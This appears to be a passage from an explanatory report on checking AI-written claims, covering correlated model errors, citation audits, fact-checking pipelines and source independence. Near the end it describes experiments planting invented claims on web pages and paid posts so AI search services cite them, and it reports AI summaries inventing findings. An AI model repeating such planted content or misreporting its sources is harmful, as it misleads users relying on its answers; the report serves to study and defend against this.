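Neither using models from different families nor changing how their votes were combined solved the problem. Each of the three most correlated pairs in the panel combined models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of checks from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate models and estimating each model's error pattern from the votes. The best of the methods that gave stable results closed only 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

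Adding weak models to a vote can lower its accuracy. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested every possible group of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. One way to avoid this is to identify the best model for the task and use the others only to raise objections.

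### The all-models-wrong rate

A method that chooses one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by picking the most suitable model for each question, can't be right on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen calls the share of such questions β. The method's accuracy is therefore at most 1 − β.

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, which gives a β of 5.2% and a ceiling of 94.8%. With so few cases the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model scored 83.6%. Combining models could in principle do much better, but it is difficult to know which one to believe on each question. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing between models on a smaller pool of 15, and the best captured about 9% of the possible gain.

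The format of the questions greatly affected how often every model was wrong. Chen found no multiple-choice science question from GPQA Diamond that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer 79 of these questions in their own words, all of them were wrong on 10, or 12.7%. This is probably because, with four options and dozens of models, at least one model usually picks the right answer, if only by luck. Most claims in AI-written text are free-form, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model would get them wrong.

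#### Why pairwise correlation can't reveal it

Researchers usually report the average error correlation between pairs of models. Chen shows that with three or more models, this can't determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three models each check 1,000 false claims, each model misses 100 of them, and every pair of models has 20 misses in common. The error correlation for each pair is then 0.11, but the misses can overlap in very different ways:

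| Misses common to each pair | All three miss | Exactly two miss | Exactly one misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 claims for every pair | 20 | 0 | 240 |
| A different 20 claims for each pair | 0 | 60 | 180 |

In the first case, 20 false claims get through whether rejection takes one objection or a majority. In the second, none get through if one objection is enough, but 60 do if rejection takes a majority. The all-models-wrong rate limits how well a vote can do, but it doesn't predict how close the vote will come to that limit.

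In practice, estimates based on pairs tend to be too low. Using the correlations between all pairs of the 67 models, Chen predicted that they would all be wrong on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual 5.2%. A simpler version of the estimate was accurate for two models and became steadily worse as the pool grew. Chen explains this with a model in which a share π of questions defeats everyone, and on the rest each of m models errs independently with probability α:

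β = π + (1−π)·α^m

If π is 5% and α is 20%, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions, three are all wrong on 5.8%, and ten are all wrong on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%.

Models that are all wrong may still give different answers. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and disagreed on the other 22. No vote could have produced the right answer to those 22, but the disagreement would have given a reviewer a reason to check them.

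### Choosing models that fail differently

Using different models helps when they are similarly accurate. Chen compared a vote among three different models of similar quality with a vote among three answers from the single best model. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing up the data. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. On a mathematics test where the different models' errors were more correlated, the mixed group's advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

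Tieman and Markou found a way to choose diverse models without knowing the right answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare them. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. To remove the effect of length and choice of characters, they repeated the comparison with the characters scrambled and kept only the difference that the scrambled comparison could not explain.

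Tieman and Markou then looked at how the same models did on ten unrelated tests. After they controlled for ability and for how similar the responses were in meaning, pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though the relationship was modest (average correlation of −0.22). Differences in meaning alone predicted shared wrong answers poorly.

From about 500,000 possible groups of five models, they selected the 200 most diverse by this measure. Under majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Choosing different models therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten. Right answers rose slightly, from 71.6 to 72.4 per 100. The models in these groups still often failed together, and the number of questions that all five got wrong fell by only about 0.4 per 100. Most of the improvement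 probably came from breaking up majorities that agreed on a wrong answer.

### What agreement and disagreement justify

Kohli's results show how much a reviewer can learn from whether models agree. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
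|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 290 | 29 |
| At least one disagrees | 430 | 251 |

A reviewer who checked the majority's answer whenever any model disagreed with it would check 251 of the 280 wrong answers, a catch rate of 90%, and 430 of the 720 right ones, a false alarm rate of 60%. The Colombian law results imply almost the same figures for 15 models, with a catch rate of at least 90% and a false alarm rate of about 63%. Comparing only two models would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

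Disagreement between models is a good reason to check a claim, but not enough to reject it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing many models on the same application, reports that the system accepted a faulty translation during a migration task. Nobody noticed until a second model, brought in to save money, produced a different result for one part. But two different outputs can both be acceptable, so a difference doesn't prove that either is wrong.

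Unanimous agreement is also informative. In Kohli's test, the panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 28% for its answers overall, so a reviewer with limited time could reasonably check unanimous claims last. But nine independent voters who all agreed would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, so the panel's agreement was far weaker evidence than it looked.

The reliability of agreement between models also depends on how difficult the claims are. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on sets in which half the claims were false. Among the simple factual statements that both models accepted, typically less than 3% were false. On three harder sets, the typical figure was between 8% and 37%. A team that has measured this rate on easy claims can't assume it holds for difficult ones.

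When models disagree, asking another model to decide reintroduces the errors that models share. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends using stronger evidence instead, such as a test of whether the output works. For a factual claim, this evidence usually comes from finding the source or redoing the calculation.

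## Checking claims against sources, calculations and tests

Two models can share a mistake because they learned from similar text. A document, a calculation or an experiment can supply information that neither model had. Checking a claim against one of these takes several steps, though, and a false claim can go undetected at any of them.

### The steps of a fact-check

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) divides automated fact-checking into choosing the claims worth checking, finding evidence and predicting whether each claim is true. A newer final step is to write a justification. With AI text, someone must first separate the claims, since one paragraph may contain a dozen.

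Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because its well-supported parts can hide a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a three-part biomedical claim. The evidence strongly supported two parts but contradicted the third, which concerned the direction of an effect. A model that judged the whole sentence had trouble detecting the contradiction, but judging the third part alone gave the right verdict. However, splitting can omit claims, which then go unchecked. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had two people compare 100 of Google's AI-written search summaries with the claims that a model had extracted from them. Of the 1,379 extracted claims, 24 were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts, including at least one from each of 62 summaries.

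Few people have time to check everything on the list, so they have to choose. Checking only the claims that look odd would miss errors such as the wrong figure for coal coke, 28.0 million Btu per short ton, which looks ordinary. Sometimes another fact-checker has already checked the claim. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches for earlier fact-checks of a claim before it gathers new evidence.

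When looking for evidence, it is better to search for the question than for the AI's answer. Someone checking the coal coke figure should look up the heat content of coal coke, because a search for "28.0 million Btu" favours pages that contain that number, possibly including the page the model learned it from. The same applies when a model does the judging. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a model judge drifts towards a score it has already seen, even when told to disregard it.

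A companion study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), measured how much accuracy depends on the search. It tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims from three public test sets. When the model searched only small collections of relevant passages, a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, and the model reached the right verdict on 65% to 81% of claims, depending on the test set. When it had to search 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or a large archive of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan follow-up searches did not recover the loss.

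A checker may have the right passage and still misjudge it. In the easy version of that test, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence should have settled. The model had all the evidence for 33 of them. It reached no verdict on 15 of those, and the system's own safety rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

Checkers often accept a source because it covers the right topic, which can let unsupported claims through. *SurveyGraph* (2026) automated this kind of check by comparing 160 sentences from AI-written literature surveys with only the titles of the papers they cited, and rated all 160 as supported or partly supported. That is unlikely to be right, since a separate reading of 24 such sentences had found two with no support. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) argues that even when a checker reaches the correct verdict on current test sets, the evidence behind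 it often does not justify it.

A checker can reach the right conclusion and still record the wrong verdict. This happened with one of the claims that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, which said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. A good record includes the source passage and the date of the check, so that someone else can repeat it. It also distinguishes between claims that a source contradicts, claims for which the checker found nothing, and claims that nobody checked.

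### How errors build up along the chain

Checking catches a false claim only if every step works. Suppose a text contains 100 false claims. The rates below for extraction and for judging evidence are roughly those Xu and colleagues measured for their system. The other two rates are assumptions.

| Step | Success rate | False claims still on the way to being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claim from the text | 83% | 83 |
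| Select it for checking | 90% | 75 |
| Find evidence that refutes it | 80% | 60 |
| Judge that evidence correctly | 96% | 57 |

Each step succeeds at least 80% of the time, but the whole process catches only 57% of the false claims. The success rates multiply, so an extra step lets more false claims through, unlike a second check on the same claim. Multiplying the rates somewhat underestimates how many false claims the process catches if the same obscure claims tend to fail at several steps, because each claim can be lost only once.

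In the same calculation, a perfect judge would raise the number caught from 57 to 60, while perfect extraction would raise it to 69. People who compare automated checkers often look only at how well they judge evidence, the step where improvement would help least in this example.

The results also depend heavily on what the team does with a claim when the search finds nothing. In the table, the team accepts it. If the team rejected it instead, it would catch another 15 false claims, for a total of 72. But if searches for true claims fail equally often, it would also reject about 15 of every 100 true claims.

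### Does the source exist, does it say this, and is it true?

A source can exist without supporting the claim attributed to it, so the two need separate checks. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an example. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had written. The summary invented a finding, crediting the paper with proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

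Illingworth and Kirsten Jack published the source in the journal *Climate Risk Management* in 2018, but the summary gave the year as 2019. A reader who searched for the title would have found that the paper exists and might have checked no further.

The source does not contain this claim. Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and analysed the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. Their qualitative study did not look at memory and does not include the 27% figure. Anyone could have discovered this by opening the paper, but Illingworth doubts that anyone could have told from the summary alone.

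The paper gives no evidence on whether poetry improves memory by 27%, so the checker would have to look for an experiment that measured memory. Whatever that search found, the summary would still be wrong about the paper. Sometimes an AI also reports a source accurately, but the source is mistaken.

Illingworth says invented references have almost stopped appearing in the answers he gets. The usual problem now is a summary that goes further than its source, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. In one part, AI summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries of the same articles to contain broad generalisations. A reader who checks the source only for the right topic and number will miss this kind of error, because both are there.

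Illingworth asks the AI to give the original source of every number and quote the exact sentence that supports it. The AI can invent the sentence too, so the quotation is only a guide to where to look. He estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten.

### How often AI citations support the claim

Recent audits suggest that leading models now rarely invent sources, but some invented citations still reach publication. Citations that do not support the claim remain common.

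Shin and colleagues checked 8,050 references in AI-written reviews of cardiology research, according to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). Between 11.5% and 29.6% were faulty, depending on the model. Only 0.6% of the faulty references were outright fabrications, while 77% had a valid number from PubMed, a database of medical literature, that belonged to a different article. A check that confirmed only that the number exists would have passed all of that 77%.

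*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports written by 14 models that could search the web. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

The supported share was higher, at 89.0%, for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 of these summaries into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

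*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined answers to unsolved biomedical research questions and found that nearly all the citations existed, but many supported the claims only partially or not at all.

| Audit | What it compared | Claims or citations without full support |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Each claim with all the pages the summary cited | 11% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each sentence with the page cited for it | 23–61% |
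| *OpenBioRQ* | Each citation with the cited paper's title and abstract | 59–96% |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that Google's summaries are several times more reliable than the research reports. A claim in an AI Overview passed if any cited page supported it, and the typical overview cited eight pages. Onweller and colleagues required support from the page cited for that sentence. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and counted uncertain cases as failures. The judges in *OpenBioRQ* saw only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the body of a paper. The worst figure in *OpenBioRQ* comes from a model with only 97 citations.

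The 11% for AI Overviews is probably too high as well. The researchers could not read cited posts on social media and video sites. If all of those posts had supported the claims, the figure would have been about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers collected them.

The error rate also depends on whether responses or individual statements are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, one of the better systems, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These figures are compatible, because if 30% of statements lack support and the errors are independent, 83% of responses with five statements will contain at least one unsupported statement.

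But most of these audits use a model to judge whether claims are supported, and models tend to pass too many claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims that a model had also judged. They agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had judged the claim fully supported and the researcher had not.

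More searching can make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues raised the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make from 2 to 150. The share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who checked only those things would not have noticed the decline. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

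A source's good reputation is also little assurance that it supports the claim. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.045) between the credibility of the sites an overview cited and whether those sites supported its claims.

### Reading across sites

If the source does make the claim, the reader still has to decide whether to believe it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. According to the Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*, the historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on a page and judging it by its contents. The fact-checkers skimmed the page and then opened other sites in new tabs to find out what others had written about it, a method called lateral reading. They were also more selective about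 which links they opened. They read less than the other groups but learned more (Stanford News, 2017).

Lateral reading works because the owners of a misleading site control how it looks and describes itself, but not what others write about it. Similarly, the polish of AI text is little evidence of its accuracy. A chatbot's answer has no publisher to investigate, so the reader has to start with the sources it cites or, if it cites none, with a search for the claim. Agreement among other sites is weaker evidence if they copied one another.

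In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the typical trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effect of the four approaches they compared. But results varied widely, and the researchers estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.33 and 1.17, so some courses may have no effect or even do harm.

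*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports less benefit in a large trial of 2,666 ordinary adults in Germany. Some learned lateral reading, and others learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable information, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, neither group was detectably different from the control group, which had also improved. The more encouraging results in the 64 experiments came disproportionately from schools and universities, where people may get more practice. All of this research is about judging websites and news, so it applies only indirectly to checking AI output.

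### Automated fact-checkers

Many automated checkers are modelled on FActScore, which Min and colleagues built in 2023 to check biographies. It splits a text into short claims, retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether they support each claim. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) replaced the splitting step for more general text, because the original step often produced claims that no outside source could confirm. SAFE, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, follows a similar procedure but searches Google for evidence.

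Recent automated checkers do well on some narrow tasks. The cardiology researchers also tested one on 270 references that experts had already assessed. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty references and, judging by its reported accuracy on the 208 sound ones, wrongly flagged only about 3 of them. Most of the faults in the researchers' larger sample were mismatched article numbers, which a system with access to the database can detect fairly easily.

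Judging whether a legal source supports a statement is harder. *GANDR* (2026) compared an automated checker with two law-trained annotators. The checker flagged 87.5% of the statements that the annotators questioned, and about 80% of its flags were justified. The sample contained equal numbers of statements from each of the checker's four verdicts, so the checker had approved only a quarter of them. In ordinary text, it would probably approve a larger share of statements and therefore miss a larger share of the questionable ones.

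#### Bigger models, more votes or more roles

In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues compared three ways to get better verdicts on claims: using a larger model, asking the same model several times, and dividing the work between several models. They tested all three on 300 real-world claims. Every system received the same evidence for a claim, mixed with passages about other claims, and could not search for more. It had to classify the claim as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking enough information.

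In the system with several roles, called a Tribunal, two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations appear in the evidence. Another model, the auditor, then decides what each quotation shows without being told which side it was proposed for. The program derives a verdict from the remaining quotations, or gives none.

| System | Right, of 300 | Refuted claims it got right, of 105 | Supported claims it got right, of 105 |
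|---|---|---|---|
| One 9-billion-parameter model | 186 | 74 | 72 |
| One 27-billion-parameter model | 156 | 73 | 44 |
| Vote of five by the 9-billion model | 196 | 83 | 74 |
| Tribunal of 9-billion models | 164 | 61 | 69 |

The larger model did worse overall, almost entirely because it accepted fewer true claims. The two models identified nearly the same number of false ones. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, while the larger one classified the evidence as insufficient. For a team that rejects everything without clear support, using the larger model would mean rejecting more true claims, not accepting more false ones.

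Voting helped slightly, and so did using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one and the single model's verdict otherwise. This combination got 195 claims right and cost about as much as voting. The Tribunal alone gave no verdict on 132 claims.

Using an auditor from another company did not make the errors more independent. The two models above, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 0.52 with each other on a scale where 0 means two models' errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always coincide. Google's Gemma scored 0.78 with the larger Qwen model.

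Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence, leaving only passages about other claims. The smaller model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger one on 21. The Tribunal marked as refuted a claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The program accepted the quotation because it was genuine, though it was irrelevant to the claim.

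These models were all fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, and the researchers had developed the models' instructions using the 9-billion-parameter model. Today's leading models may do considerably better. The sample also contained an unusually large share of disputed and unresolved claims, so these figures do not estimate accuracy on everyday text.

### Recalculating and running code

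Some checks, the simplest being arithmetic, give a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the evidence. Repeating the steel company analyst's multiplication would give the same total, which confirms the multiplication but not the input of 28.0. Recalculating catches errors in arithmetic and units, but it can catch a wrong input only if the checker compares the result with something measured separately, such as the plant's heat output.

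Someone also has to decide what the program compares. In the fact-checking experiment above, one false claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three single models refuted the claim, but every version of the Tribunal failed to reach a verdict. In the version the researchers describe in detail, a rule in the program allowed it to compare numbers only for a time period stated in the claim, and the claim stated none.

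Running a program tests a claim about what it does, but only for the inputs tried. Most of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed at least once after passing their initial tests. If one model writes both the program and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Tests taken from the original specification, or written by someone who has not seen the program, are less likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

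### Reproducing a result

A dispute about the origin of some widely used encryption standards ended in October 2026 with a result that anyone can reproduce. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the background. Each of the standards uses a mathematical object called an elliptic curve, which is derived from a 20-byte number called a seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to plant a hidden weakness. The best-known story was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke sentence.

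Claude found a more mundane explanation, that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the time on the computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, verified this by writing his own program to run the procedure. For the curve P-256, the program starts the generator from the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and takes 20 bytes at a time as candidate seeds. Candidate number 1,842 is the published seed.

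A match like this is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 candidates for each second would produce about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers. Twenty bytes can take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values, so the chance of matching a particular seed by accident is less than 1 in 10³⁶, and the procedure reproduces several seeds.

Valsorda worked from Anthropic's explanation, so his check was not independent in the usual sense. That matters less than it would for a second opinion, because his program's output could be compared with seeds that had been public since 2000. If the explanation had been wrong, the numbers would not have matched. Anyone can run the program, so nobody has to trust Claude, Anthropic or Valsorda.

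The match does not explain why the NSA skipped some seeds. The procedure produces about as many valid seeds that were never published as ones that were, and Valsorda found no good explanation for this. The match also does not by itself settle whether the curves contain a hidden weakness. Valsorda points out that someone free to choose any second in two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have had only about a billion options (30 bits). The best-known theory of how the NSA could have planted a weakness required 70 bits. This makes the theory untenable, but the conclusion depends on cryptographers' understanding of what such a weakness would require as well as on the match.

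Few claims can be checked against something as exact as a published seed. Repeating a medical trial gives a similar result at best, and people can disagree about whether it is similar enough. Rerunning someone's analysis on the same data is easier, but it will reproduce any error in the data.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical argument. Someone writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether anyone finds it convincing. This removes nearly all the risk of a gap in the reasoning.

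A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement means the same as the claim in words. It would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no even primes greater than 2 and so no exceptions. A formal statement whose conditions accidentally contradict each other also applies to nothing, and can be proved for the same reason.

Definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. It also defines division by zero to give zero. These conventions are convenient and do not make the logic unsound, but a familiar-looking formula may have a slightly different meaning than it does in a textbook.

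People therefore still have to check the statement and the definitions it uses, which are often much shorter than the proof. Trying the statement on a few simple cases can reveal that it is empty or too weak. If an AI translated the claim into formal language, it also helps to have someone who has not seen the original wording translate it back, and to compare the result with the original.

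## When several sources rest on one origin

People can prove or recalculate only a few kinds of claim, so for most others they look for several sources that agree. Suppose someone checking the coal coke figure finds five web pages that give 28.0 million Btu per short ton. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the figures came from five laboratories that measured the coke separately. But if four of the pages copied the fifth, the effective number of checks is one, because there was at most one measurement and any mistake on the fifth page appears on all of them.

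### How one claim spreads to many pages

The simplest way for several sources to share one origin is copying. When dozens of newspapers print the same news agency report, each version looks like separate reporting. Copying can also keep a bad number in circulation for years. Hundreds of news stories have repeated an estimate that identity theft costs $48 billion a year, although critics have shown many times that the estimate is highly inaccurate.

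Sometimes a claim's original source later cites a copy of the claim as evidence, which is known as circular reporting. In 2008, an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it is also called the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. Newspapers began to use the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source. A reader who followed the footnote would have found a real newspaper article that supported the claim. Only the Wikipedia article's edit history would have shown that the claim appeared there before the newspaper printed it.

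Language models can create the same loop without anyone intending it. A model that learned the figure 28.0 in training writes it into a company's blog post, and a search engine indexes the post. Someone then asks another model about coal coke, which finds the post and answers 28.0 with a link. A reviewer who opens the link will find that the page supports the claim, even though the first model wrote the figure without a source.

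Other pages exist mainly for chatbots to find. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) describes a test in which two of Perplexity's search models were asked for the best products in 380 software categories. Their sources included three sites, apparently under common control, that had published 215,128 machine-written pages of recommendations. The Pravda network consists of about 150 sites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. It republishes state media and influencers and produces no original content, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Lawfare describes a less direct route, in which a false story spreads through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise them repeat it.

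### How much AI-written text a checker will meet

Estimates of how much of the web AI has written depend on which pages researchers sample. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) took 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran the text through AI detectors, which look for patterns typical of language models, and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used one of the same detectors on English-language pages from the same archive. They reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for those it missed, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

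The marketing agency Graphite studied articles, including those that rank in Google Search, rather than all web pages. Its figure for new articles comes from Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract.

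| Pages sampled | Study | Share AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| English-language web pages, July 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues | 10% |
| Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues | 24% |
| New online articles | Graphite, in Axios | about 50% |
| Articles ranking in Google Search | Graphite | 14% |
| Articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity | Graphite | 18% |
| Pages cited by four chatbots | Allaham and Diakopoulos | 16% |

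AI text makes up about half of new articles but a much smaller share of what search engines and chatbots show people. Detector errors are unlikely to explain the 50% figure. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Graphite's detector wrongly flagged only 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT.

The 16% figure for chatbot citations is probably too low. The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages that chatbots cited, the true share would be about 23%. The measured share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

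The share of pages containing AI text varies widely by site. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the sites best connected to other important sites, compared with 27.5% from the least connected. In the Pew study, the share was about 1% on US government and university domains.

These studies did not measure whether the pages were accurate, and many may be. But AI-written pages rarely show where their facts came from, which makes them hard to check. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the chatbots had cited 28 AI-written pages from Factually, a self-described "AI-powered research tool" whose homepage includes the warning "Accuracy is hard." A reader who opens one of those citations to check a chatbot's answer is comparing it with another AI's answer.

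### Whether planted pages work

Two experiments in 2026 measured how easily someone can plant a claim in AI answers. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 claims on subjects with little or no reliable coverage and published one web page for each. One page explained why small aircraft are always red, citing a fictitious "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42% when the researchers had put it on an established site or submitted it to Google for indexing. Only 27% of the answers that used its content included a warning. Asking the question sceptically made little difference.

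For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues posted articles on public platforms where almost anyone can open an account. Within a week, eight of ten AI search services cited their posts about an invented concept. They also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. It published 13 posts on five platforms in 28 minutes, and one AI service cited a post within an hour. Someone who found those posts would have seen agreement across five sites, although all the posts came from a single paid order.

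Planted posts had much less effect on subjects that people already discussed. Once a service cited one of the team's posts about the invented concept, 63% of its answers from then on cited the posts and 32% repeated a made-up detail from them. For an opinion topic with plenty of existing coverage, the figures were 19% and 4%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found little evidence that the Pravda network had changed chatbots' answers generally by flooding the web. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions based on the network's claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed. A month earlier, NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Almost all the citations in the April test came from questions about obscure claims that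 mainstream outlets had not covered, so the researchers blamed gaps in reliable coverage.

These results are compatible, because Guerra and colleagues chose topics where a planted page would have little competition. The 31% estimate applies to such topics and is of little use for ordinary questions. But it does mean that agreement between pages is weakest as evidence for obscure claims, where the only pages available may be a few by one author.

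Local politics can be one of those subjects. In a NewsGuard audit described in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48% of 168 chatbot answers about elections cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

### Repeating the AI's own search

A check can also share an origin with the answer if the checker searches the same way the AI did. Suppose a chatbot searches the web for the heat content of coal coke, reads the top result and answers 28.0. A reviewer types the same question into the same search engine, opens the same page and sees 28.0. This check would catch the chatbot misreading the page, but not a mistake on the page itself. If the reviewer reads only the AI summary above the search results, the check may not even catch a misreading, since the summary could repeat it.

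Using a different AI service helps to the extent that it finds different sources. Liu and colleagues compared the sites that the ten services cited in answers to the same 120 questions. On average, two services shared fewer than seven of their 20 most-cited sites, but Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten. Two services that cite different sites may still rely on copies of the same report, so the reviewer has to find out where each site got the claim.

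### How to count independent sources

The aim is to count origins instead of pages. For a claim that matters, a checker can take these steps:

1. Trace each page to its origin. Follow links and phrases such as "according to" until you reach someone who did not take the claim from anyone else. If a page gives no source, treat its origin as unknown and don't count it.
2. Compare dates and wording. Find the earliest version, using a web archive if the printed date seems doubtful. Two pages can arrive at the same correct figure separately, but a shared misspelling, odd phrase or unusual mistake suggests copying. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 sites in an AI-driven influence campaign and found that 50 had published fragments of the instructions given to the model, including "Talk About Putin Positively".
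3. Ask who had direct access to the fact, for example by measuring it, witnessing it or deciding it. A site called News-USA Today quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who do not exist, according to the group's account in Techdirt. The foundation knows who works there, so asking it is better than finding more articles that quote the same people.
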